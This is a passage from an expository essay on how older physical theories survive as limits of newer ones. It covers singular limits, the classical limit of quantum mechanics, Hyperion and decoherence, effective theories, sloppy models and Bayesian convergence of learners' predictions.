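
εx² + x − 1 = 0,

where ε is a small positive number. At ε = 0.01 the equation has two solutions, about 0.990 and −100.99. At ε = 0.0001 they are about 0.9999 and −10,001. One solution approaches 1, while the other runs away towards minus infinity. Setting ε to zero leaves x − 1 = 0, whose only solution is 1. Someone who knew only this shorter equation could not tell that there had been a second solution.

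This is a *singular limit*, in which the behaviour at the end point differs in kind from the behaviour approaching it. Not every small number in an equation produces one. The solutions of x² + εx − 1 = 0 are about 0.995 and −1.005 at ε = 0.01, and 1 and −1 at ε = 0, so both solutions remain. In the first equation, ε multiplies the highest power of x, so setting ε to zero turns a quadratic equation into a linear one.

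In *Singular Limits*, Berry (2002) argued that most limits connecting physical theories are singular, because the theories use very different concepts. His examples include classical mechanics as a limit of quantum mechanics, light rays as a limit of light waves, and thermodynamics as a limit of the statistical mechanics of many particles.

### Letting Planck's constant vanish

Planck's constant, h, sets the scale of quantum effects, and physicists often write ħ for h/2π. In one dimension, Schrödinger's equation for a particle of mass m and energy E is

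−(ħ²/2m) d²ψ/dx² + Vψ = Eψ,

where V is the potential energy and the square of the wave function ψ gives the probability of finding the particle at each place. Here ħ² multiplies the highest derivative, much as ε multiplied x². Setting it to zero leaves (V − E)ψ = 0, which allows the particle only at points where V equals E. A classical particle would be momentarily at rest there, but it would also move through the region in between. Newton's mechanics has to come from somewhere else.

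Since h is a constant of nature, "letting h go to zero" needs explaining, as letting c go to infinity did. Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, takes it to mean that h is negligible compared with a classical action, a quantity in the same units as h, such as momentum times distance. For an electron in Bohr's smallest orbit, the ratio of h to momentum times the orbit's length is 1. For a 5-gram marble rolling 10 cm at 1 cm/s, the ratio of h to momentum times distance is about 10⁻²⁸.

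Berry's simplest example has two beams of particles with the same momentum p, travelling in opposite directions. Each beam alone has an intensity of 1, so classically the intensity of the two together is 2 everywhere. In quantum mechanics each beam is a wave with wavelength λ = h/p, and the combined intensity at position x is

I = 4 cos²(2πx/λ) = 2 + 2 cos(4πx/λ).

This swings between 0 and 4, producing light and dark bands called interference fringes. Making h smaller shortens the wavelength and packs the fringes more closely, but it does not make them fainter. At a point exactly 1,000 wavelengths from the origin, the intensity is 4. If the wavelength shrinks by one part in 4,000, the same point is 1,000.25 wavelengths away and the intensity is 0. The intensity at that point keeps swinging between 0 and 4 however small λ becomes, so it has no limit as λ goes to 0.

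The average does have a limit. The cosine averages to zero over many fringes, which leaves 2, the classical answer. Thomas Young, who explained interference two centuries ago, used this idea to answer a critic who thought that two lights shining on a wall ought to cover it with fringes. Young replied that they do, but that a hundred of the fringes would not cover the point of a needle. Random disturbances average out the fringes just as a coarse detector does. Berry calculates that if the disturbances spread the phase of the waves (their position in the cycle of crests and troughs) by about half a turn, the average of cos² differs from one half by only about a billionth.

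The classical intensity is therefore the limit of the averaged quantum intensity, not of the quantum intensity itself. The averaging requires information beyond the two waves, such as the width of the detector or the disturbances acting on the beams.

### Liboff's box and rotator

Bohr found agreement with classical physics in large orbits, and many textbooks turn this into a rule that quantum mechanics becomes classical as the quantum number n goes to infinity. Liboff (1984) gave two simple counterexamples in *The correspondence principle revisited*.

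One is a particle in a cubical box with sides of length a. Its permitted energies are

E = (h²/8ma²)(n₁² + n₂² + n₃²),

with one whole number for each direction. By the rule that Bohr used for the atom, the light from any jump between two of these energies has a frequency that is a whole multiple of h/8ma². For an electron in a box one nanometre wide, the multiples are about 91 trillion cycles per second apart. Higher quantum numbers give higher frequencies, but the gaps stay the same size. A classical particle can bounce back and forth at any speed, so its possible frequencies have no gaps.

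The other counterexample is a rigid rotator, such as two atoms joined by an unbending rod. Its frequencies are whole multiples of h/(4π²I), where I is the body's resistance to being set spinning. Neighboring frequencies of carbon monoxide are about 115 billion cycles per second apart, and this gap would be the same at every frequency if the molecule were perfectly rigid. In hydrogen, the gaps narrow as the orbits get larger, so the textbook rule works.

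The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in Liboff's two cases, the quantum frequencies approach the classical ones as h goes to zero, but not as n goes to infinity. For a one-gram marble in a box 10 cm wide, where h is tiny compared with the actions involved, the quantum and classical frequencies differ by about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ cycles per second. A vibration at that frequency would take nearly 4 × 10²¹ years to complete one cycle.

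Ghazi Hassoun and Donald Kobe proposed in 1989 that physicists should take both limits together, keeping the product nh equal to a fixed classical action. The box in one dimension shows why this works. In state n the particle's speed is v = nh/2ma, and a jump to the next state down gives the frequency

(v/2a)(1 − 1/2n).

A classical particle with speed v would go back and forth with frequency v/2a. If n grows while nh stays fixed, v also stays fixed, the quantum frequency approaches the classical one, and the gap between neighbouring quantum frequencies, v/2an, shrinks to zero. If n grows while h stays fixed, v grows in proportion to n, so the gap stays the same.

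### Saturn's tumbling moon

For some systems the limit in h also conflicts with a limit in time. Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn with an average radius of about 142 km, tumbles chaotically, so a small difference in its starting orientation grows exponentially. Zurek and Paz, in *Why We Don't Need Quantum Planetary Dynamics*, took the difference to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 42 days. Quantum mechanics does not allow a body to have both an exact orientation and an exact spin, so there is always some spread for the chaos to magnify.

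They estimated the time until quantum and classical predictions part as

t ≈ 42 days × ln(A/ħ),

where A is an action for Hyperion, its orbital energy multiplied by its 21-day orbital period. Zurek's review *Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical* puts A/ħ at 10⁷⁷. The logarithm of this enormous number is only 177, so the time is about 20 years. An action ten times larger would add just 97 days. For regular motion the time grows as a power of A/ħ instead, and even the fourth root of 10⁷⁷ is about 10¹⁹.

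After those 20 years an isolated Hyperion would be in a *superposition* of very different orientations, a state in which the alternatives can interfere with one another as Berry's two beams do. Berry got 37 years, using a time constant of 100 days and a ratio of 10⁵⁸. In *Decoherence, chaos, quantum-classical correspondence, and the algorithmic arrow of time*, Zurek estimated a corresponding time of about 700 million years for the planets of the solar system, much less than its age of 4.6 billion years.

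This is consistent with the claim that the time for which the theories agree goes to infinity as h goes to zero. They agree at a given time if h is small enough, but they eventually disagree if h is fixed. Since h has a fixed value in our world, Zurek and Paz argue that physicists should ask how long the agreement lasts at that value.

They explain why Hyperion looks classical by *decoherence*, the loss of interference through contact with the surroundings. Interference depends on a steady relation between the phases of different parts of the wave. Berry estimates that a single particle of sunlight striking Hyperion shifts its phase by about 10¹¹ radians, and roughly 10³⁰ such particles arrive every second. Each has less than 10⁻³⁷ of Hyperion's rotational energy, so together they barely affect the tumbling. But by Berry's rough estimate they destroy the interference in 10⁻⁵³ seconds, though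 he warns against taking the exact number seriously.

Zurek and Paz describe how random kicks from outside keep the motion classical. Chaos stretches the range of possible states in some directions and squeezes it in others, and the quantum corrections grow as it gets narrower. The kicks blur the range, which stops the narrowing. If the remaining width is large enough compared with ħ, the corrections stay negligible.

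Wiebe and Ballentine, in *The Quantum Mechanics of Hyperion*, objected that the 20-year estimate measures the wrong thing, namely how long the centre of the quantum wave follows a single classical path. A cloud of classical moons with slightly different starting positions would also spread over every orientation, and that would not count as a failure of classical mechanics. They therefore compared the quantum probabilities with those for such a cloud. They added that decoherence does not narrow the spread, so it could not restore agreement with a single path. *Quantum Chaos and Quantum-Classical Correspondence* similarly distinguishes the failure to follow a path, which happens soon, from an observable difference in probabilities, which seems extremely unlikely.

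Wiebe and Ballentine modelled a moon turning about a fixed axis. The real value of ħ was too small to simulate, so they solved the equations for a series of larger values and extrapolated. The difference between the quantum and classical averages of the spin grew exponentially at first, then levelled off at a value proportional to the two-thirds power of ħ. For Hyperion this value is about 5 × 10⁻³⁷, on a scale where one turn per orbit is 2π. The extrapolation covers more than fifty powers of ten, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the difference could be far larger and still be undetectable.

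The full set of probabilities behaved less smoothly, because the quantum curve was the classical curve with an extremely fine ripple that did not fade as ħ shrank. A little averaging removes the ripple, as with the two beams. They estimated that detecting it on Hyperion would require measuring the moon's spin to within about 10⁻⁶⁰ radians per second. They concluded that decoherence destroys a fine structure that nobody could have observed.

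Schlosshauer, in *Classicality, the ensemble interpretation, and decoherence*, replied that the two sides had answered different questions. Wiebe and Ballentine assumed that a quantum state describes only the statistics of many similar systems, so they saw no problem with a superposition of orientations. Zurek asked why nobody ever finds a single moon in such a superposition. Agreement between quantum and classical predictions for Hyperion's spin does not answer Zurek's question, because if Hyperion were isolated, some other measurement would always reveal the superposition. Decoherence explains why nobody can carry out that measurement.

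The two sides largely agree about what an astronomer will record, but they disagree about what it would take to recover the classical idea of a single moon with a definite orientation at every moment. Wiebe and Ballentine's simulations cannot settle this disagreement because they compare only statistics.

### Why melting is sharp

Thermodynamics describes melting as a jump. At 0 °C and normal pressure, ice turns to water and absorbs heat without getting warmer. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter from its particles, has trouble producing a jump. It starts from a sum over all the states the particles can be in,

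Z = Σ exp(−E/kT),

where E is the energy of each state, T the temperature and k a constant of nature. Quantities such as the heat content follow from the logarithm of Z. Each term varies smoothly with temperature, and adding up a finite number of smooth positive terms, then taking the logarithm, gives another smooth curve. A sharp corner or jump can appear only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

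A crude model shows how the jump develops. Suppose that a sample of N molecules is either all ice or all water. Near the melting temperature T₀, 273 degrees above absolute zero, the probability that it is water is

1 / (1 + exp(−2.65 N (T − T₀)/T₀)).

The number 2.65 is the heat needed per molecule to melt ice, divided by kT₀. The probability climbs from 1 to 99 per cent over about one degree for 1,000 molecules, a thousandth of a degree for a million, and about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ degrees for a gram of water. Real samples can be part ice and part water, and surfaces complicate the melting of small ones, but the curve sharpens with size for the same reason. It is smooth for every finite N and becomes a step only in the limit of infinite N.

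The averaging that removed the fringes does not give a smooth fluid at the critical point. As water and steam are heated together under pressure, they become more alike, and at the critical point, about 374 °C, the difference between them disappears. Normally one can treat a fluid as continuous by averaging over distances much larger than the spacing between its molecules. Berry points out that this fails there because fluctuations occur at every scale, so the fluid looks uneven from any distance.

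### Whether singular limits defeat reduction

Batterman concluded from cases like these that the limit is singular and that "no reductive relation obtains between the two theories", as quoted in *'Formal' vs. 'Empirical' Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction* (2015). He illustrates this with a cosine wave that, like the intensity of the two beams, oscillates faster and faster as its wavelength goes to zero and has no limit.

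The same work attributes to Berry the view that singular limits generally block reduction, but Berry writes that quantum mechanics does reduce to classical mechanics in the appropriate limit, and he asks readers not to take him for an antireductionist. He thinks singular limits make the reduction harder and produce new phenomena near the boundary between theories. One example is supernumerary rainbows, the faint extra bands just inside the main bow. In ray theory, the main bow is bright because light rays crowd together there. Interference between waves adds the extra bands, which draw closer together as the wavelength shrinks and have no counterpart in ray theory.

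Batterman is right that the wave pattern itself has no classical limit, but the averaged pattern does have one, and physicists can calculate it. The missing limit alone therefore does not show that no reductive relation exists. Whether the averaged limit counts as reduction depends on whether the new theory may use facts about detectors and surroundings. Post's formula seems to allow them, since it restricts the new theory to suitable conditions, although Post himself treated quantum mechanics as the exception to his principle.

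Butterfield (2011) argues in *Less is Different* that reduction and emergence are compatible. He defines reduction as deduction and emergence as behaviour that is new and robust compared with that of some other system, so one can deduce emergent behaviour by taking a limit. The step in the ice model is new, since no finite sample has one, yet it follows from the formula when N goes to infinity. Butterfield adds that a weaker but still vivid form of the behaviour appears before the limit, so we need not regard the infinite system as physically real. A gram of water, for example, melts over a range of only 3 × 10⁻²⁰ degrees.

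Another of his examples, the method of arbitrary functions in probability theory, resembles the fringes. Suppose a ball rolls onto a strip painted in equal, alternating red and black stripes, starting with red, and the probability of it stopping in a given place rises steadily from zero at the near end. With one stripe of each colour, the chance of red is 25 per cent. With 25 of each it is 49 per cent, and it approaches 50 per cent as the stripes get finer. The same limit holds for any smoothly varying probability, and the approximation is already good with a finite number of stripes.

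John Norton's distinction between approximation and idealisation, which the flat map illustrated earlier, supports Butterfield's second point. We can use the step as an approximate description of a real gram of water without imagining an infinite block of ice. The distinction matters because a limiting value need not belong to any limiting object. For example, a staircase between opposite corners of a square with one-metre sides has a total length of two metres however many steps it has. As the steps get smaller, the staircase approaches the diagonal, which is about 1.41 metres long. The length of a very fine staircase is therefore given by the limit of the lengths, two metres, and not by the length of the diagonal.

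This reply works best where the finite curves approach the limiting one closely. It is less helpful at the critical point, where physicists need to explain why very different substances behave alike. Even there, any real sample is finite, so its fluctuations cannot be larger than its container.

According to *The Geometry of Reduction* (2018), Benjamin Feintzeig interprets letting ħ vanish as changing to units suited to larger and larger systems, so nobody has to imagine worlds with a different constant. For example, ħ is about 1 in units natural to an atom and about 10⁻⁵⁷ in the units Wiebe and Ballentine used for Hyperion. Fletcher treated the speed of light in the same way.

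Feintzeig is mainly concerned with the rules for combining measurable quantities. In quantum mechanics the mathematical operations for position x and momentum p give different results in different orders, with

xp − px = iħ,

where i is the square root of −1. In classical mechanics the order makes no difference. As ħ shrinks, the right-hand side goes smoothly to zero, so this relation has a well-behaved limit even though the waves do not. Whether the classical limit is singular therefore depends partly on which part of the theory one follows. Fletcher found a similar dependence when he asked which quantities have to agree in relativity.

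However, changing units does not guarantee classical behaviour. As *The Geometry of Reduction* points out, a quantum state can be spread widely over both position and momentum whatever the value of ħ. To show that the state's average position follows Newton's laws exactly in the limit, physicists must also assume that the state is narrow in both. For a chaotic body such as Hyperion, that assumption soon fails unless something outside the body keeps breaking its state into narrow pieces.

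### Classical mechanics in quantum form

Classical and quantum mechanics look less different when physicists write them in the same mathematics. Bernard Koopman in 1931 and John von Neumann in 1932 put classical statistical mechanics into the mathematical form of quantum theory. *The Prodigy That Time Forgot* (Callender, 2023) explains the result through a fable.

In the fable John von Newton, born in Hungary in 1603, discovers this version of mechanics while the plague keeps him at home. He describes a cannonball by a wave function Ψ that obeys

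i ∂Ψ/∂t = LΨ,

where L is an operation built from the classical laws of motion. The square of Ψ gives the probability of each combination of position and momentum. The equation looks like Schrödinger's, and von Newton even has a rule that Ψ collapses to a single value when somebody makes a measurement. Yet every probability he calculates is the one that ordinary classical statistics would give.

Unlike a quantum wave function, Ψ depends on both position and momentum, and its phase does not affect its size. If cannonballs pass through two openings in a wall, the pattern on the far side is the sum of the patterns for each opening, without interference fringes. Callender reports that the same four postulates give classical mechanics if xp − px = 0 and quantum mechanics if xp − px = iħ.

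Von Newton's critics want to know what cannonballs are made of and what counts as a measurement. Some of his followers say only a being with a soul can cause a collapse, and others say it takes a medieval device such as a catapult. In 1687 Isaac Newton publishes a theory in which particles always obey one law, whether or not anyone is watching. Newton's supporters derive all of von Newton's predictions from it, and people forget von Newton.

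Callender uses the story to defend Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, in which particles have definite positions. He argues that many objections to Bohm would have applied equally to Newton if the theories had been developed in the opposite order. Opponents can reply that Bohm's theory has peculiarities that Newton's lacks, and Callender grants that the cases differ. His point about mathematics does not depend on that dispute. Wave functions, collapse and a division between observer and observed all appear in a theory whose predictions are entirely classical, so none is distinctively quantum.

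Koopman and von Neumann's version of classical mechanics agrees with Newton's about every probability, but Newton's also gives each cannonball a path. Someone who had only the Koopman-von Neumann version could predict how often shots would land on each part of a castle wall without having the idea that each ball had a definite position in flight.

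## Why old laws survive in theories of finer detail

Convergence on the truth, the effort of starting again and coherence all explain the survival of old laws partly by what scientists do. Physicists also explain it by how matter behaves. Large-scale behaviour usually depends on only a few features of the finer detail, so any deeper theory that gets those features right will reproduce the old law.

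A particle that hops at random along a row of sites can follow different rules. Under a one-site rule, it moves one site left or right with equal probability. Under a two-site rule, it stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves two sites, left or right with equal probability. After one hop, the particle is never at its starting point under the one-site rule, but is there 75 per cent of the time under the two-site rule. After 100 hops, the probabilities are 7.96 and 7.99 per cent. Both rules have an average movement of zero and an average squared movement of one, and after many hops the probability of finding the particle at a given site depends on little else about them.

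Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, analysed a similar particle with seven hopping probabilities. After one hop, an observer can measure all seven equally well. After many hops, the observer can still measure the rates at which particles appear or vanish, drift and spread, but the remaining details become increasingly hard to detect. Those three quantities are the only ones in the diffusion equation, which describes dye spreading through water. Machta and colleagues remark that one cannot work out the angle between a water molecule's bonds by measuring diffusion, and does not need the angle to predict diffusion. The diffusion equation is an *effective theory*, which is accurate down to some scale and leaves out finer detail.

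### The decoupling theorem

In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a similar result for quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics and special relativity to describe particles. Suppose a theory contains some light particles and one much heavier particle. At energies far below the heavy particle's mass (converted to energy by E = mc²), it can affect the light particles only by changing the values of constants, such as charges and masses, or by adding corrections that shrink as a power of k/M, where k is the energy of the process and M is the heavy mass. Bonanno and Polonyi state the theorem in much this form in *Renormalization Group Analysis of the Heavy Field Decoupling in a Scalar Theory*.

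At low energies, a heavy particle's main effect is to shift constants that experimenters have to measure anyway, so the measured values include that effect even if nobody knows the particle exists. Physicists can therefore delete the particle from the equations, adjust the constants and get nearly the same predictions, which they call *integrating out* the particle. *The Standard Model as an Effective Field Theory* (2017) credits the decoupling theorem, which describes this result, with an important role in the rise of effective theories in the 1970s.

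*Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms* gives two examples. Physicists could discover quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, without knowing the larger theory that now contains it. And the theory of the strong nuclear force works as well with five kinds of quark as with six at energies below the mass of the top quark, the heaviest kind.

*Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014), a thesis on how spacetime might emerge from something deeper, lists three conditions for the theorem. The full theory must be renormalisable, meaning that a finite number of measured constants can absorb the infinities that arise in its calculations. The light and heavy masses must be well separated, and the energies must be small compared with the heavy masses.

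### Fermi's theory of weak decay

In the 1930s Enrico Fermi devised a theory of radioactive beta decay in which four particles interact at a single point. The theory also describes how the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, decays into an electron and two neutrinos. One constant, G, sets the strength of the interaction.

In the modern theory, the muon turns into a neutrino by emitting a W boson, a heavy particle that almost immediately turns into an electron and another neutrino. The W contributes this factor to the calculation:

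g²/(M² − q²) = (g²/M²)(1 + q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ + …).

M is the mass of the W, g is how strongly it interacts, and q² is the square of the energy it carries minus the square of its momentum, in units where c = 1. All the energy comes from the muon, so q is at most the muon's mass. The muon's mass is 0.106 GeV (billion electronvolts, a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass) and the W's is 80.4 GeV, so the correction q²/M² is at most (0.106/80.4)², or about two parts in a million. Without it, the factor is the constant g²/M², which is Fermi's G apart from a numerical multiplier.

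As with Newton's formula for kinetic energy, we can use the omitted terms to predict where the approximation will fail. When q is 10 GeV, Fermi's constant is about 1.5 per cent too small. At 40 GeV the exact factor is a third larger than Fermi's constant, and near 80 GeV the expansion is useless because collisions can produce real W bosons.

Strictly, the decoupling theorem does not cover this case. The work on kaons calls the weak interaction a prominent example of non-decoupling, because removing the W leaves Fermi's four-particle interaction, which is not renormalisable. The W also gets its mass M from its interaction with a background field of strength v, so M is proportional to gv, where g is the weak coupling. *TASI-2013 Lectures on Flavor Physics* (2015) explains that decoupling fails for particles made heavier by a larger g, since g/M stays fixed. Doubling g would double the W's mass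 but leave the muon decay rate about the same.

Fermi's theory still works at low energies because its errors shrink as q²/M². An old law can therefore survive under weaker conditions than the theorem requires, but physicists then have to check the size of the corrections in each case.

### Parameters that hardly matter

Many models, especially in biology, contain no heavy particle to remove. James Sethna, Mark Transtrum, Benjamin Machta and colleagues have studied such models statistically. They ask how much a model's predictions change when its parameters (its adjustable numbers) change, compared with the error in the measurements. If a model predicts the values y₁, y₂ and so on, with measurement errors σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the sensitivities form a table with an entry for each pair of parameters θₐ and θ_b:

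Fₐ_b = Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂θₐ)(∂yᵢ/∂θ_b)/σᵢ².

Statisticians call this table the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the data constrain the corresponding combination. The researchers call a well-constrained combination *stiff* and a poorly constrained one *sloppy*. In muon decay, for example, changing g/M is stiff, while changing g and M in the same proportion is sloppy.

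*Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews examples from cell biology, cosmology, power grids and particle accelerators. In most of them, the eigenvalues are spread fairly evenly over many powers of ten. Machta and colleagues calculated that, in some models, measuring one of the sloppier parameter combinations would take about ten billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest. When the eigenvalues are spread this way, the model's possible predictions form a shape that Quinn and colleagues call a hyperribbon, much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick.

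Machta and colleagues traced the hierarchy of parameter combinations in their physical models to coarse observation. In a model magnet with 13 parameters, they found no such hierarchy when they observed every site. When they observed only a sparse subset of sites, most combinations became harder to measure, but two stayed easy to measure, corresponding to the magnet's temperature and the external magnetic field.

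A large gap between scales cannot be the whole explanation. Quinn and colleagues report that a model of a cell's chemical network stays sloppy even when all its reaction rates are set to one, which removes any built-in difference between fast and slow reactions. For a large class of models, they attribute this to smoothness. If a curve bends only gently, a few measured points nearly determine its values between them, so extra parameters can change the predictions only slightly.

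The pattern also depends on what people measure, and experiments that measure each parameter separately produce no hierarchy. The standard model of cosmology is sloppy, but observations of the radiation left over from the early universe are precise enough to fix all its parameters.

### Reducing a model of an enzyme

Transtrum and Peng Qiu turned these ideas into a procedure for simplifying models, the manifold boundary approximation method. For example, suppose a sample contains two radioactive substances that decay at different rates. One edge of the model's possible predictions is the limit in which one substance decays instantly. At that edge, the model needs only the other substance's decay rate, so it has one parameter fewer.

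Transtrum and Qiu (2015), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, applied the method to an enzyme, a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. The enzyme binds a molecule of raw material at a rate set by k₁. It then either releases the molecule unchanged, at a rate set by k₂, or converts it into product, at a rate set by k₃. If e, s, x and p are the concentrations of free enzyme, raw material, occupied enzyme and product, then

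ds/dt = −k₁es + k₂x and dp/dt = k₃x.

They fixed the total amounts of enzyme and raw material and asked the model to predict the amount of product at three times.

The method begins with a set of parameter values and finds the combination of parameter changes that the data constrain least. In this case, the combination was to raise log k₁ by 0.84, lower log k₂ by 0.23 and raise log k₃ by 0.49, or any multiple of those changes.

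The computer then follows that combination to the edge of what the model can predict. The least-constrained combination changes along the way, so the computer keeps recalculating the direction and follows a curved path. Here k₁ and k₂ both became infinite at the edge, although k₂ had been falling at the start, so extending the initial direction would have given the wrong limit.

The modeller then works out what the equations become at the edge. Although k₁ and k₂ grow without bound, their ratio K = k₂/k₁ stays finite. Dividing the equation for s by k₂ gives

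(1/k₂) ds/dt = −es/K + x.

As k₂ becomes infinite, the left-hand side vanishes, which leaves x = es/K. The total enzyme e₀ equals e + x, so x = e₀s/(K + s), and

dp/dt = k₃e₀s/(K + s).

Leonor Michaelis and Maud Menten published this law in 1913, and biochemists still use it. They assumed that binding and release are in balance. The method reached the same assumption from the parameters that the data did not constrain.

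The simplified model has two parameters, k₃ and K, instead of three. The modeller adjusts them until its predictions match those of the original as closely as possible, then starts again from the least-constrained combination. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (Transtrum, Hart and Qiu, 2014) describes the two edges that come next. At one, K goes to zero, every enzyme molecule is always busy and the reaction runs at the constant rate k₃e₀. At the other, K and k₃ both become infinite while their ratio stays finite, and the rate is proportional to s. Biochemists recognise the first as the behaviour of an enzyme when raw material is plentiful and the second as its behaviour when raw material is scarce. After one more step, the reaction either never happens or finishes instantly, so the modeller should stop before taking it.

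The method also works on much larger models. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) reports that the method reduced a model of signalling inside cells from 48 parameters and 29 equations to 12 parameters and 6 equations.

*Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (Transtrum, 2016) acknowledges that its method for simplifying models is only partly automatic. Someone has to choose which predictions to preserve, recognise the limit at the edge of the model's set of possible predictions, and do the algebra. Different choices can lead to different simplified models. Some models have no such edge, such as a straight-line fit, whose predictions extend without limit in every direction.

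### Newton's mechanics as an edge

Transtrum argues that many familiar approximations in physics are edges of this kind, including the limits in which the speed of light or the number of particles becomes infinite, and those in which Planck's constant or the spacing between atoms becomes zero. Quinn and colleagues likewise treat Newtonian mechanics as an edge of special relativity and classical mechanics as an edge of quantum mechanics. They present this as a new description of known connections, which earlier physicists had already arranged geometrically.

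The airliner described earlier is an example. Suppose engineers already know its mass and speed very accurately. They measure its kinetic energy at 250 m/s to one part in a million and fit the relativistic formula, treating 1/c² as the only unknown. From this they can conclude only that c is more than about 217 km/s, which is less than a thousandth of its real value. Since 1/c² = 0 fits equally well, they can set the parameter to zero, the edge of its possible range, and use Newton's formula.

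Newton's formula works for the airliner because v²/c² really is tiny, whereas the enzyme's binding and release may not really be fast compared with conversion. Treating them as fast is acceptable if it makes no detectable difference to the measurements. Quinn and colleagues accept this and defend simple models as reflecting how much information the data contain. A law that survives for this reason may fail when somebody takes a new kind of measurement, such as the amount of occupied enzyme, even under the same conditions.

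### The same law from different mechanisms

If large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of parameters, many different deeper theories will share the same approximate laws. Any theory with a heavy particle that gives the right value of G and the same pattern of interactions will contain Fermi's account of muon decay. This explains why new theories often recover old laws, but recovering one is weak evidence for any particular theory, since its rivals can recover the same law.

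Physicists cannot tell from the shared law which mechanism is at work. Three small magnets in a row, each pointing up or down, illustrate this. If neighbouring magnets point the same way 90 per cent of the time, the two outer magnets agree 82 per cent of the time. The outer magnets also agree 82 per cent of the time if neighbours point in opposite ways 90 per cent of the time. Someone who can see only the outer magnets can describe their tendency to align as a direct interaction between them, but cannot learn whether neighbours tend to align or oppose each other. Transtrum and colleagues discuss a chain of this kind and a different magnet with longer-range interactions. When they ignored some of the sites, both reduced to the same effective model.

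The Michaelis–Menten law for enzymes is a chemical example. In 1925 George Briggs and J. B. S. Haldane derived it from a different assumption, that the amount of occupied enzyme stays nearly constant. The law's constant K then equals (k₂ + k₃)/k₁, where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the rate constants for binding, release and conversion. With k₁ = 100, k₂ = 49 and k₃ = 1, K is 0.5, and the enzyme releases 49 molecules unchanged for every one it converts. With k₁ = 2, k₂ = 0 and k₃ = 1, K is also 0.5, but the enzyme never releases a molecule unchanged. If enzyme is scarce, both cases yield almost identical amounts of product after a brief initial period.

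Physicists who had only Fermi's theory were in a similar position. They could predict muon decay to a few parts in a million without the idea of a W boson. With light, by contrast, physicists kept Maxwell's equations and gave up the ether. Structural realists take such cases as evidence that science gets structure right. But in the example of the magnets, opposite interactions between neighbours produce the same relation between the outer magnets, so even the structure may be right only at the level people have observed.

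### Where scales may not separate

General relativity can itself be treated as an effective theory. The natural length scale for quantum gravity is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m. Physicists expect quantum corrections to gravity to be roughly the square of the ratio of this length to the distance involved. At one metre, the correction is about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰.

Some physicists nevertheless doubt that scales separate neatly once gravity is included. Particle physicists normally probe shorter distances by colliding particles at higher energies. But enough energy in a small enough region would form a black hole, and a black hole gets larger as its energy increases. Beyond a certain energy, more powerful collisions would therefore involve larger distances. This would break the link between high energy and fine detail that the usual arguments for decoupling rely on.

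The energy of empty space is another difficulty. In quantum field theory, a particle's contribution to this energy grows as the fourth power of its mass, so heavy particles contribute most. Physicists can absorb these contributions into a measured constant, as they do with charges and masses. But rough estimates of the contributions from known particles exceed the value inferred from the expansion of the universe by a factor of more than 10^50, so other contributions would have to cancel them almost exactly.

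*Appearing Out of Nowhere* stresses that effective theories depend on well-separated masses. If gravity mixes the scales, physicists would need another explanation of why general relativity works so well without the finer detail. A successor to general relativity would still have to match the measurements that general relativity already matches.

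## What two learners with the same predictions must share

People in online discussions of reasoning use the name Egan's law for the demand that a new theory match the measurements its predecessor matched. The name comes from the line "it all adds up to normality" in Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Quarantine*. The law doesn't require the new theory to keep the old interpretation of those measurements. A theory of light has to explain why a straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, but it need not imply that the stick is bent. Likewise, relativity has to predict the clock readings that led people to think everyone shares one present, but it need not imply that they do.

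The researcher John Wentworth thought this ought to be a theorem as well as a law. Suppose a pattern in some data is very unlikely to be a coincidence, or allows a much shorter description of the data. Any good model of the data obviously has to predict the pattern, but Wentworth asked what else every good model must contain. He hoped for results about structure, such as which parts of the data become independent of each other once some further quantity is known.

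Some who replied were doubtful. One said that nothing guarantees a simple mapping between two theories of the same data, since one can construct contrived computer programs that behave badly. Wentworth answered that he knew of no theorem or counterexample showing this. Another objected to Wentworth's use of quantum mechanics as an example, because physicists have not settled how a single outcome emerges from a quantum state. This objection, like the dispute about Hyperion, is more about concepts than numbers.

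### Agreement about what happens next

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible course of events and revises those probabilities as data arrive. In the oldest relevant result, from 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two such learners see the same data, their predictions about the whole future will converge, provided that neither rules out anything the other considers possible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the condition as being rational and "not too opinionated".

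QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two learners watching a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. Before the first flip, one expects heads with probability 11 per cent and the other with probability 89 per cent. After 600 flips they put the chance of heads on the next flip at about 63.5 and 64.7 per cent. They still disagree more about some long-run questions, such as whether the share of heads will eventually settle below a particular figure. The largest gap between their probabilities for any future event fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over the 600 flips, and it keeps shrinking. (Strictly, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover a coin fixed at exactly 65 per cent, a value to which both learners gave probability zero, and QuantEcon uses another theorem for that case.)

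The condition matters because if one learner is certain that the coin lands heads half the time and the other is certain that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, no number of flips will change either's mind.

Even perfect agreement about the future tells us nothing about concepts. Suppose one learner believes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias and considers all values equally likely at first. After k heads in n flips, this learner's probability of heads on the next flip works out as

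(k + 1)/(n + 2).

Two learners can make the same predictions about every flip of a coin even if only one of them has the concept of the coin's bias. The other applies a formula to predict each flip. Statisticians call the bias a *latent variable*, meaning one that is not observed directly but that a model uses to explain the observations.

### Natural latents

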